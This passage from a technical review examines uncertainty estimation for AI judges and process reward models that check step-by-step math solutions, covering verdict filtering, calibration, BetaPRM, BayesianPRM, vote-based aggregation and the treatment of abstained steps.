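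Another complication is that F1 depends on how common errors are among the kept steps. Suppose the judge always catches 67% of errors and wrongly flags 21% of correct steps, as it did on the full set. Its F1 then varies with the share of erroneous steps:

| Share of steps with errors | F1 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 |
| 11% | 0.40 |
| 17% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.53 |

A filter that kept most of the erroneous steps and discarded mainly correct ones could therefore raise F1 from 0.40 to 0.50 without making the verdicts any more reliable. This effect could explain part of CoT Entropy's gain but not all of it, because such a filter would slightly lower the accuracy of the kept verdicts, and the AUPRC shows that accuracy rose. Reporting the number of erroneous steps kept, with separate precision and recall, would show whether the effect contributed to the gain.

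The same table shows that most solutions in this test set contained an error, so the result may not carry over to other settings. A stronger solver would make fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the same judge's flags would be false alarms and its F1 would be lower.

### Other uses for ten critiques

Ye and colleagues use each uncertainty score to filter the same low-temperature verdict. They don't test deciding the verdict by a vote across the ten critiques instead.

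A majority vote would need no new critiques and would leave no step unchecked. If voting alone raised F1 to 0.45 at full coverage, half of the apparent benefit of abstaining would be available without abstaining. One could then filter the majority verdicts and measure how much abstaining adds. Voting works well enough elsewhere that leaving it out is a serious omission. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes UniversalPRM, a reward model trained on labels that judge models produced by majority vote. It came within 0.7 points of the team's own best score on ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first wrong step.

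A second missing baseline is a judge with a higher threshold for flagging errors. The judge flagged more than twice as many steps as contained errors. Requiring an average "error" probability of, say, 0.8 instead of the usual 0.5 would remove many false alarms at full coverage, though it would also lose some caught errors.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues made such a correction through the prompt. They told GPT-5-mini that it was rating too few steps as sound, by how much, and on which kinds of step, then asked it to grade again. On 1,000 steps from PRM800K, its F1 for finding unsound steps rose from 0.146 to 0.192, and its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. These figures aren't comparable with those of Ye and colleagues, because Murugaboopathy and colleagues count neutral steps as unsound. False alarms fell by half, and the judge did not abstain on any step.

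But on a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely changed, from 57.1% to 58.3%. The judge had become less strict without becoming better at telling good steps from bad ones. Filtering could raise F1 in much the same way, because discarding doubtful flags has a similar effect to requiring stronger evidence before flagging a step. Testing whether filtering does more than this would require comparing CoT Entropy with a judge whose flagging threshold had been tuned on other data.

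### How firm the numbers are

Ye and colleagues report small standard deviations, such as 0.017 for CoT Entropy's AUROC. These measure how much the results vary when the same judge samples new critiques of the same 1,152 steps. They don't include the further variation that a different set of problems would add.

CoT Entropy's AUROC of 0.680 is based on about 260 wrong verdicts and 890 right ones. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.02, for a 95% interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.72, so CoT Entropy is clearly better than chance. Its lead over the similarity score with MiniLM, which reached 0.661, is much less certain, although a comparison on the same steps is more precise than the two separate intervals suggest.

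Even that standard error is probably too small, because the formula treats the steps as independent. Steps in one solution share a problem, so a single misreading of the problem may make several of the judge's verdicts wrong. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues allowed for this in regressions on PRM800K steps, their standard errors grew by a factor of 3 to 3.5. The factor for an AUROC may well differ, but 1,152 steps from 150 problems contain considerably less information than 1,152 independent steps would.

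The ranking of methods depends on the metric, as the two embedding models show. Ye and colleagues conclude that NV-Embed, the stronger embedding model, captures differences between critiques better than MiniLM, and its AU-F1C is higher (0.330 against 0.304). But MiniLM has the higher AUROC and AUPRC, and NV-Embed's AUPRC is lower than that of random discarding.

These results all come from one judge, one dataset and one prompt, which Ye and colleagues say could be improved. The prompt asks for JSON output, with the reasoning before the yes/no verdict. This format could matter for newer judges, because Qi and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini answered in JSON, the probability of its verdict was above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. With verdicts this certain, the full version of CoT Entropy would give almost the same scores as the discrete version, which did worse in the original test.

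### The two parts of the uncertainty

Ye and colleagues also filtered by each part of the entropy separately. Filtering by disagreement between critiques, the part they call epistemic, worked almost as well as filtering by the total, though the previous section gave reasons to doubt their explanation. Filtering by uncertainty within each critique worked less well, but still better than random discarding.

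They contrast filtering with active learning, in which a model selects the examples it would learn most from and researchers usually focus on epistemic uncertainty.

Duan and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty in active learning for process reward models. Their model made several predictions for each step. They measured epistemic uncertainty by how much these predictions differed, and aleatoric uncertainty by how close their average was to 0.5. A stronger model then labelled only the solutions that contained an uncertain step. The model trained on half the labels matched the F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench that it reached with all of them. Using both kinds of uncertainty to select solutions worked better than using either alone. So the finding that the epistemic part is nearly sufficient may be specific to judges that write critiques, rather than true of checking mathematics in general.

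### Later tests

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication with either the same judge or a newer one. Several later experiments resemble parts of the test.

In the closest study, *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues also use PRM800K. They score each step by how closely it resembles steps in other solutions that reached the correct answer to the same problem, and keep the 80% of steps with the highest scores. Between 75.7% and 85.7% of the kept steps were correct, depending on how they measured resemblance.

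This method uses the score itself to check each step, with a low score suggesting an error, so there are no judge's verdicts to discard. The best AUROC, 0.818, measures how well the score separates correct steps from wrong ones, so it can't be compared with the 0.680 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also give no figure for the unfiltered PRM800K steps, so we can't tell how much the filter helped there.

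They also report what a filter discarded in tests on three other datasets, a kind of figure missing from the original experiment. GPT-4o labeled 15% to 22% of the lowest-scoring 20% of steps as correct. On the same datasets, they tried a version of P(True), in which a model labels each step correct or incorrect. Its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.53, so it was close to useless, though not as strongly reversed as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues.

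Qi and colleagues tested filtering outside mathematics, on a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini. At the job site Indeed, where they work, the judge checks whether AI-written statements about jobs and candidates agree with the source documents. It lists the individual claims, checks each one and then gives a verdict. A small statistical model estimates the verdict's reliability from features of this written analysis, such as whether the separate findings support the verdict and whether the quotations appear in the source.

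| What the judge checked | Accuracy of all verdicts | Verdicts set aside | Share of wrong verdicts removed | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether attributions are accurate | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| Whether job details are accurate | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| Whether skills are relevant | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

These results are much stronger than the estimate above for CoT Entropy, which had to discard 40% of verdicts to remove 60% of the wrong ones. But this method learns from labelled verdicts, while CoT Entropy uses no labels. The threshold was also the one that best separated right from wrong verdicts, so one fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The method also doesn't work for every kind of check. When GPT-4.1-mini looked for exaggerated promises, the AUROC was 0.459, slightly below chance.

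The same work includes a comparison with CoT-UQ, a method closer to CoT Entropy. CoT-UQ samples five lines of reasoning and measures how far they agree. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, its AUROC was 0.652 for checking news summaries against the articles and 0.582 for checking claims against Wikipedia. Both are lower than the 0.680 for mathematical steps, which suggests that agreement between samples is a modest signal in other domains too.

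How well a filter works also depends on the judge. For *ConfProBench*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) asked 14 models to state the probability that each step in a scientific solution was correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated correct steps 48 percentage points higher on average than wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B the difference was only 3 points, so a filter using its confidence would barely separate the two. They also changed the wording of the steps, or the accompanying images, without changing the meaning. Depending on the model, the stated confidence moved by more than one percentage point in 16% to 62% of steps, but by more than 20 points in fewer than 10%. Such changes would thus rarely make a confident verdict uncertain, but they could easily push a verdict already near the threshold across it.

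*VERDICT* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about images, in which several verifiers score candidate reasoning steps and the system rejects candidates on which they disagree. When the system instead kept those candidates and lowered their rank according to how much the verifiers disagreed, accuracy fell by 0.97 percentage points on a benchmark of diagrams and by 0.26 points on one about three-dimensional scenes. On 3DSRBench, another three-dimensional benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.02% to 60.31%.

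## Trained reward models that report how reliable each score is

CoT Entropy requires eleven generations per step. A process reward model (PRM) can instead output an uncertainty estimate with each step score, using almost no extra computation.

Most of this work uses the prefix success probability as the training target, because a program can estimate it without human labels. The resulting uncertainty is therefore about whether the solver will succeed, and only indirectly about whether the latest step is valid.

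### PRM scores and observed success rates

If a PRM's score is a success probability, continuations from prefixes that score 0.8 should succeed about 80% of the time. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six language models as solvers. They solved 500 competition problems from MATH500 and 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder contest for US high-school students. The solver wrote eight continuations from each prefix, and the observed success rate was the share that reached the correct answer.

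Two measures describe the gap between scores and success rates, and both are best at zero:

- The Brier score is the average of (score − success rate)².
- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the scores into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. It takes the difference between the average score and the average success rate in each bin, then averages these differences, with fuller bins counting more.

Suppose two prefixes always lead to the right answer and two never do. A PRM that scores all four at 0.5 has an ECE of zero, because they share one bin with an average success rate of 0.5, but its scores don't distinguish the good prefixes from the bad ones. A PRM that gives the good prefixes 0.8 and the bad ones 0.2 is far more useful, yet its ECE is 0.2. The second PRM does have the better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.25 for the first.

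The main PRM tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an ECE of 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME, depending on the solver. Nearly all the error on AIME was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, overestimates contributed 0.402 of the 0.414 Brier score.

One reason is that the PRM's input contains the problem and the steps but not the identity of the solver, so a prefix gets the same score whether a strong or a weak model continues it.

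The training labels can also inflate scores. With hard Monte Carlo labels from eight continuations, a prefix with a true success probability of 0.3 gets the label 1 94% of the time, because one success is enough. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would give that prefix a score of 0.94.

The third reason is that local correctness differs from prefix success. Zhang and colleagues built the Qwen PRM to score whether the current step is correct, so a high score can be right even if the solver later gets stuck. These results therefore don't show that the PRM scored the steps incorrectly.

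Overestimated scores do no harm when a system only picks the highest-scoring solution, as long as the scores rank the solutions correctly. Overestimation matters when the system compares a score with a fixed cut-off or uses it in a calculation. A well-calibrated model can still rank solutions badly. Park and colleagues found that another PRM, ReasonEval-7B, was relatively well calibrated from the start, but when it chose among 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, only 62.8% of its choices were correct, compared with 75.6% for a single solution taken without selection.

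### Predicting a cautious success rate

The usual fixes apply one correction curve to every score, which might turn each 0.9 into 0.6. Park and colleagues fitted three of these (temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning) on easier problems, and all three did poorly on AIME. They instead fine-tuned the PRM separately for each solver, so that the correction could depend on the kind of question and the position of the step. Their training data came from 500 problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations from each prefix.

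The fine-tuned PRM outputs three quantiles of the success probability: 10%, 50% and 90%. The true probability should fall below the 10% quantile in only one case out of ten. For quantile level β, prediction r and observed success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

and training minimises its average over the three levels. At β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high costs 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low costs only 0.02. The average loss is smallest when about 10% of the observed rates lie below the prediction.

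This lower quantile then determines how many solutions to sample for each problem, a method called instance-adaptive scaling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To get at least one correct solution with probability C, a solver needs

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. With C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts for p = 0.5 and 44 for p = 0.1.

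An average would be a poor choice for p here. Take ten problems that the PRM can't tell apart, eight with a success probability of 0.6 and two with 0.1. The average is 0.5, which gives seven attempts and only a 52% chance of a correct solution on each of the two hard problems. The 10% quantile is 0.1, which gives 44 attempts and raises that chance to 99%, but many of the attempts on the eight easier problems are unnecessary.

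The formula covers only the chance that the samples include a correct solution. The PRM still has to select it, and Park and colleagues use the original, uncalibrated scores for this.

### How much sampling this saved

The table shows some of the results with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 solutions per problem.

| Problems | Solver | One solution | 64 solutions for every problem | Adaptive number | Share of samples used |
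|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% |
| MATH500 | R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.9% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| AIME | R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| AIME | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

The method works as intended on MATH500, where it used 23% to 64% of the samples across all six solvers and lost 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy.

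On AIME, the adaptive method saved almost no samples, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points for R1-Qwen-7B. Using 4% fewer samples is unlikely to explain that drop, especially since Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7 points with 91% of the samples. Chance is a more likely cause. One AIME problem is worth 1.7 points, and the fixed-budget accuracies all correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests they come from a single run, while the adaptive figures are averages over 100 trials.

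The same calculation failed with uncalibrated scores because it assigned only about one sample per problem. The average of 1.04 samples on MATH500 implies that the PRM gave at least 96% of the problems a score of 0.99 or more. But this is a weak baseline, because the system sets the number of samples before the solver has written anything. The PRM therefore had to score the question alone, although PRMs normally learn to score steps.

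In beam search, the system repeatedly extends several partial solutions and uses scores for actual steps to keep the most promising. One version of the adaptive rule used between 37% and 99% of the fixed beam search budget on MATH500. Accuracy changed by about a point or less for four solvers and rose by 4.6 and 15.2 points for the other two. These results come from single runs in which the system selected partial solutions only at every fifth step.

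The PRM's calibration figures are least informative where they look best, on problems the solver almost never gets right. Fine-tuning reduced the PRM's ECE for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME from 0.236 to 0.004 and its Brier score from 0.194 to 0.003. This solver succeeds in only 0.4% of its attempts, so a program that predicted zero for every prefix, without reading any of the steps, would have an ECE of about 0.004 and a Brier score no higher than that. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can reward a predictor that always returns the average. When they gave every bin equal weight, the error was 0.131.

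The stronger solvers show a milder form of the same problem. A question gets the full 64 samples only when the PRM predicts a lower quantile of about 0.07 or less, so using 96% of the budget means that the PRM made such predictions for most AIME questions. These predictions may be accurate as cautious estimates, but they give little guidance on which questions deserve more attempts.

### Learning the whole distribution

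Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so the predicted 70% quantile can be below the 60% one, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport rearranges one distribution into another with the least movement. For single numbers, this rearrangement never swaps the order of two points, so the resulting quantile curve never falls. "Conditional" means that the curve depends on the PRM's internal activations for the prefix. Users can read any quantile off the curve without retraining.

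When a reward model predicts a full distribution over the success probability p, the number of samples can also depend on how uncertain p is. Suppose we want a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. If p is known to be 0.5, four attempts are enough. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is still 0.5, but reaching 90% takes 16 attempts.

For the Qwen PRM, this method lowered the Brier score by an average of 44% on MATH500 and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. The quantile regression in that comparison is simpler than the original, with a single layer trained on fixed activations, and the MATH500 figures include problems from the training set. With the Math-Shepherd PRM, the method made the Brier score on AIME 52% worse than with no correction. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the underlying PRM ranks prefixes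 and is sensitive to differences between training and test problems.

### BetaPRM: a score and a concentration

Both of these methods correct a finished PRM. Li and colleagues build the uncertainty into the PRM's own training. Their model, BetaPRM, describes the success probability of each prefix with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve:

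- The mean μ is the usual PRM score. BetaPRM computes it from the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No".
- The concentration κ determines how tightly the curve clusters around the mean. A small extra layer computes it from the model's internal activations.

The standard deviation for a step is then

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

When the mean is 0.8, σ is 0.18 at a concentration of 4 and 0.04 at a concentration of 99. An ordinary PRM would output 0.8 in both cases.

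The concentration can capture how much the success probability varies among prefixes that the model can't tell apart. If each prefix has a success probability of exactly 0.8, the ideal concentration is very high. If half have 0.6 and half have 1.0, the mean is still 0.8, but the standard deviation is 0.2 and the matching concentration is 3.

The training labels are counts: K successes among N = 16 continuations. A standard PRM treats K/N as the correct answer, despite its sampling noise. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count likely. With a = μκ and b = (1 − μ)κ, the probability of the count is

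P(K) = (N choose K) · B(K + a, N − K + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function. This is the Beta-Binomial distribution, and the loss is −ln P(K). For a prefix with μ = 0.8, the loss works out as follows:

| Observed successes | Loss at κ = 4 | Loss at κ = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 16 | 2.26 | 1.47 |
| 8 of 16 | 3.37 | 4.75 |

A high concentration lowers the loss when the count is close to the prediction and raises it when the count is far off. To keep the loss low, the model has to output high concentrations only where its means are usually accurate.

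Li and colleagues add a second term to the loss, proportional to |μ − K/N| · κ. This term can only lower the concentration κ, and it has the strongest effect where the mean μ is furthest from the observed rate K/N. Its gradient doesn't change μ directly. They tried leaving the term out for one model, and its accuracy in the selection test below fell by about one point.

### Penalising solutions with many uncertain steps

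Li and colleagues use σ to choose among 16 sampled solutions. Each solution's score is

average of μ over its steps − λ · (share of its steps with σ above τ)

where τ is a threshold that between 10% and 30% of all steps exceed, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose solution A has an average step score of 0.85, but three of its six steps are above the threshold. Solution B averages 0.80 and has no such steps. With λ = 0.5, A drops to 0.60 and B wins.

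BetaPRM is the nearest trained counterpart to abstaining on uncertain steps. Ye and colleagues ignore an uncertain verdict, so it counts neither for nor against the solution. BetaPRM instead keeps the step's score in the average and also treats the uncertainty as a reason to prefer another solution. A correct but long-winded solution to an unusual problem could therefore rank below another solution.

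On four benchmarks of problems with images, BetaPRM chose correct answers more often than a standard PRM trained on the same data. The average gain ranged from 1.29 percentage points with InternVL3-14B as the underlying model to 3.37 points with InternVL2.5-8B, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 36.7%.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the uncertainty estimate. The comparison changes both the training loss and the selection rule, and Li and colleagues don't report how well BetaPRM selects by its mean alone. They chose λ and τ from a grid of 15 combinations but don't say which data they used. If they used the benchmarks, the reported gains would be somewhat too high.

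BetaPRM checked individual steps about as well as the standard PRM. On VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions to problems with images in which people have labelled every step, its F1 differed from the standard PRM's by between −0.57 and +1.16 points, depending on the underlying model. BetaPRM's score in this test was μ − 0.5σ, so the results already include any benefit from using the uncertainty estimate this way.

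BetaPRM has been limited to problems with images because it needs the number of successful continuations for each prefix, and the only public dataset Li and colleagues know of that reports these numbers is VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has about 3.2 million labelled steps.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

The system also uses σ to save computation. It starts with four solutions and adds up to four at a time, to a maximum of 16. It ranks them by the average of μ − 0.5σ and puts a margin of 0.3 times the average σ around each result. It stops adding solutions when the top solution's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other solution.

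For example, suppose the leader is at 0.80 and its closest rival is at 0.70. If the average σ is 0.1 for both, the leader's lower limit (0.77) is above the rival's upper limit (0.73), so sampling stops. If the average σ is 0.2, the limits are 0.74 and 0.76, so sampling continues. The margin of 0.3 standard deviations was tuned and carries no statistical guarantee.

When sampling continues, the system repairs the strongest rival. It picks the earliest step where μ − σ is below 0.3, or the most uncertain step if there is none. It then keeps everything before that step and generates new continuations from there.

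Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, this saved 17% to 34% of the generated tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. On OlympiadBench, the smallest of the four benchmarks, the gain was two problems. Without early stopping, the system saved fewer tokens, and accuracy stayed the same or fell on every benchmark. Li and colleagues suggest that additional candidates can lead an imperfect PRM to pick a wrong solution. Some of the accuracy gain may therefore come from giving the PRM fewer candidates to choose from.

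They also tried the same procedure with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) as a substitute for σ. Accuracy was 0.7 to 3.6 points lower than with BetaPRM, and the system used more tokens in seven of eight comparisons. This supports the learned estimate, but the comparison was unfair because the substitute is larger than σ and the multipliers stayed the same. At a mean of 0.8, for example, the substitute is 0.4, more than twice BetaPRM's σ at a concentration of 4. The margins were therefore much wider, which delays stopping.

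### BayesianPRM and the change of solver

BetaPRM learns from the continuations of particular models, and its concentration can't reflect what happens when a different model takes over. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts to make this explicit:

score − success rate of the new solver = (score − success rate of the training solver) + (success rate of the training solver − success rate of the new solver)

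They call the first bracket PRM uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty, where the policy is the model that generates the solution. If the score is 0.90 and the training solver succeeds 85% of the time but the new solver only 40%, the total error of 0.50 is 0.05 of PRM uncertainty plus 0.45 of policy uncertainty. More training data could reduce the 0.05, but the 0.45 would remain even with a perfect PRM.

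Their model, BayesianPRM, addresses each part separately:

1. Twenty small scoring layers on top of one shared language model each estimate the success probability. A different fixed random network is attached to each layer to keep the estimates from becoming identical.
2. Another small network assigns weights to the twenty estimates for each prefix. It learns from separate data to favour the layers whose estimates best explain the observed success counts.
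3. The system multiplies each weight by exp(−estimate/0.05) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This favours low estimates and needs no training.

The last step can lower the score sharply. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have a weighted average of 0.81. After the adjustment, the lowest estimate has 97% of the weight and the final score is 0.61.

Qiao and colleagues compared the models on four benchmarks of problems with images. They used InternVL3-8B as the solver and as the base model for every PRM. The last column shows F1 on VisualProcessBench.

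| Method | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy, best of 16 | F1 for step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 54.3% | – |
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% | 59.8 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% | 60.8 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% | 62.2 |

BetaPRM was worse calibrated than the standard PRM, yet slightly better at choosing solutions. This is possible because the choice depends only on which solution scores higher. If two solutions should score 0.3 and 0.2, a PRM that outputs 0.9 and 0.7 still chooses the better one despite its poor calibration, while a PRM that outputs 0.25 and 0.26 is well calibrated but chooses the worse one.

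Qiao and colleagues don't explain why BetaPRM's calibration was worse. One possible reason, based on the loss table above, is that a mean far from the observed rate produces a smaller loss when the concentration is low, so training may do less to correct it.

These calibration measures test only BetaPRM's mean, not whether σ is accurate. Testing σ would require checking whether success rates scatter more widely around the mean where σ is larger. Li and colleagues show how the concentration develops during training and how useful it is for selection, but they don't report this check.

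BetaPRM's advantage in selection was also smaller here than in the original work, at 0.7 points compared with 1.46 for the same underlying model. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the solver, it was only 0.1 points. The solvers and some benchmarks differ, so this isn't an exact replication. Across three training runs, accuracy on a single benchmark typically varied by 0.6 to 1.5 points, so an average difference of 0.7 could partly be noise.

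BayesianPRM's higher F1 should be read with similar caution. The test used the same threshold for every PRM, counting steps that scored above 0.8 as correct. BayesianPRM's scores are lower by design, so it flags more steps at that threshold. Choosing the best threshold for each PRM, as Li and colleagues did, would show whether BayesianPRM separates good steps from bad ones more accurately.

The downward adjustment also assumes that the new solver is weaker than the one used to produce the training labels. If the new solver is stronger, the second bracket in the formula is negative, and lowering the score increases the error. This is common when a PRM stays in use while newer solvers replace the old ones.

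When labels from the actual solver are available, the fairest comparison for BayesianPRM is with quantile regression on the same data. BayesianPRM had a lower Brier score (0.123 against 0.167) and chose correct answers slightly more often (56.8% against 56.0%).

For selective verification, though, BayesianPRM has the drawback of combining all the uncertainty into a single cautious score. A score of 0.6 could mean that every layer's estimate is 0.6 or that most of the estimates are 0.9, and someone deciding whether to abstain would want to know which. The spread of the twenty estimates would distinguish these cases, but the method doesn't report it.

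### Combining PRM scores with votes

The majority vote in the table came within 0.7 points of the standard PRM without using any step scores. Agreement among a solver's answers is a sign of confidence, and *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) combines this agreement with PRM scores in two ways. Both methods score a solution by its lowest step score.

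- The hybrid vote accepts the most common answer if at least half of the solutions agree on it. Otherwise, it takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution.
- The weighted vote computes each answer's frequency and its average PRM score. It rescales both so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and then averages them.

The rules can disagree. Suppose that eight solutions produce three answers:

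| Answer | Solutions | PRM score of each | Rescaled frequency | Rescaled score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The hybrid vote picks 14, the weighted vote picks 7, and the PRM alone picks 2. If there are only two answers, and one is more common but the other has the higher average score, the rescaling always makes them tie at 0.5, however large the differences are.

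Han and colleagues tested the rules on text-only mathematics, with up to 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both combinations did better than the majority vote or the PRM alone with each of three PRMs, and the weighted vote was usually the more robust of the two. The room for improvement was limited because all 128 answers were correct on more than half of the 500 MATH problems, and none were correct on roughly 100. The choice of rule could therefore affect the result on at most about 150 problems.

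The majority vote was reliable when the correct answer appeared more than 60 times and often failed when it appeared fewer than 20 times. The PRM could still find some of these rare correct answers, but it also made mistakes on problems where the vote was right. The hybrid rule therefore does not use the PRM when the solver's answers are consistent, and it does not measure whether the PRM is uncertain. Han and colleagues warn that both combinations may reduce accuracy when the vote performs poorly.

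### Better answers without better step verdicts

The same experiments show that choosing good answers depends only weakly on judging steps accurately. Han and colleagues trained one of the three PRMs themselves, using 40,000 solutions with automatic labels. Its average F1 on ProcessBench was 40.3, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, yet it gave the best answers of the three when combined with the weighted vote.

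Its labels partly explain the low F1. If a solution's final answer is correct, the labelling procedure marks every step as correct. If the answer is wrong, the procedure looks for an error where the solver's uncertainty rises most and marks every step before that point as correct, including any earlier mistake. A PRM trained on these labels can learn which solutions tend to succeed without learning to locate the first error.

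A gain in Best-of-N accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a PRM's uncertainty estimate identifies unreliable step verdicts. A direct test would repeat Ye and colleagues' filtering experiment with σ as the uncertainty score. The test could use VisualProcessBench, which has 26,950 labelled steps, over twenty times as many as they used. The published F1 scores for BetaPRM and BayesianPRM on this benchmark cover all non-neutral steps, with no abstention.

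Such a test may also go less well than the selection results suggest. If solvers reliably repair a certain mistake, BetaPRM should learn a high mean and a high concentration for the faulty step. Both would correctly forecast the solvers' success, but a filter that discards steps with high σ would keep the faulty step as one of its most trusted.

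## What unchecked steps mean for the whole solution

A proof fails if a single step is wrong, and the judge may have abstained on that step. More reliable verdicts on the other steps therefore don't guarantee more reliable verdicts on whole solutions. In the PRM800K sample that Ye and colleagues filtered, each flawed solution has exactly one wrong step, the last. If the judge abstains on 20% of steps, and on wrong steps as often as on others, it will leave the only wrong step unchecked in about 26 of the 129 flawed solutions. It could be right about every other step in those 26 solutions and still miss the error.

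False alarms also add up over a solution. On the counts reconstructed earlier, the judge flagged 21% of correct steps. If these mistakes were independent, only 16% of sound solutions of average length (7.7 steps) would have no steps flagged. Even at a 10% false alarm rate, only 44% would have none.

### Four ways to treat an abstained step

The usual score for a solution with K steps is the product of its step scores. If each step score is the probability that the step is right given that all earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right, even if the steps aren't independent.

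Suppose a checker has to choose between two five-step solutions. Solution A omits a minus sign in one step. The checker scores that step 0.60, which is uncertain enough that it abstains, and scores the other four 0.95 each. Solution B is correct, and all its steps score 0.94.

| Treatment of the uncertain step | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention (keep 0.60) | 0.49 | 0.73 | B |
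| Count it as correct | 0.81 | 0.73 | A |
| Count it as wrong | 0 | 0.73 | B |
| Leave it out of the product | 0.81 | 0.73 | A |
| Withhold judgement on A | none | 0.73 | B |

Leaving a step out of a product is the same as multiplying by 1, so it counts the step as correct. Both treatments pick the wrong solution here, although the checker would have picked the right one if it hadn't abstained. The faulty step's low score was useful evidence, and abstaining discarded it. Scoring a solution by its lowest step score or by its average has the same problem. When the uncertain step is dropped, A's lowest score rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and its average rises from 0.88 to 0.95, so A beats B under both rules.

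Counting an uncertain step as wrong or withholding judgement loses a good solution if the step is sound. The two treatments differ most when every candidate has an uncertain step. Counting those steps as wrong gives every candidate a score of zero, so the scores can't be used to choose between them. If the checker withholds judgement instead, the user learns that it has no answer, and the system can pass the case to a stronger checker.

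One wrong step is enough to reject a solution, so if the checker has confidently found an error, the solution can be rejected even if the checker abstained on other steps. A consistent policy would be to reject a solution if any retained verdict is "error", accept it if every step has a retained "no error" verdict, and withhold judgement otherwise.

For ranking solutions, a well-calibrated score of 0.60 is the right factor to use. Discarding uncertain scores helps only if they are misleading. Even then, replacing them with the share of such steps that are sound in labelled data would be safer than replacing them with 1.

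### How much the scoring rule matters

Lightman and colleagues tried counting neutral steps, which their labellers considered neither wrong nor helpful, as either positive or negative. They also tried combining step scores by either the product or the minimum. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, accuracy ranged only from 77.4% to 78.2% across these combinations, a difference of four problems out of 500. But neutral steps are mostly sound, so this is weak evidence about steps on which a checker abstains because it may be wrong.

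Multiplying step scores slightly favours short solutions. Five steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. Leaving uncertain steps out of the product raises a solution's score in the same way, so solutions with more uncertain steps move up the ranking.

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how a missing step affects which of 32 candidate solutions is selected. The test replaced one candidate with a copy of another that had one step removed, then scored the copy afresh. The selected solution changed more often when step scores were combined by their product than by their geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the K-th root of the product of K scores. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points across seven scoring models and two benchmarks, but was only about one or two points for a Qwen PRM. An abstaining checker ignores a step's score but leaves the step in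 the text, so its effect could be larger or smaller.

The choice of rule affected final answers much less. With the Qwen PRM on 500 unedited MATH problems, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 problems, but got 372 and 369 answers right. Other comparisons of scoring rules also found small differences. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that using only the last step's score did about as well as the product. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average did slightly better than the minimum, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

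### How many solutions are checked throughout

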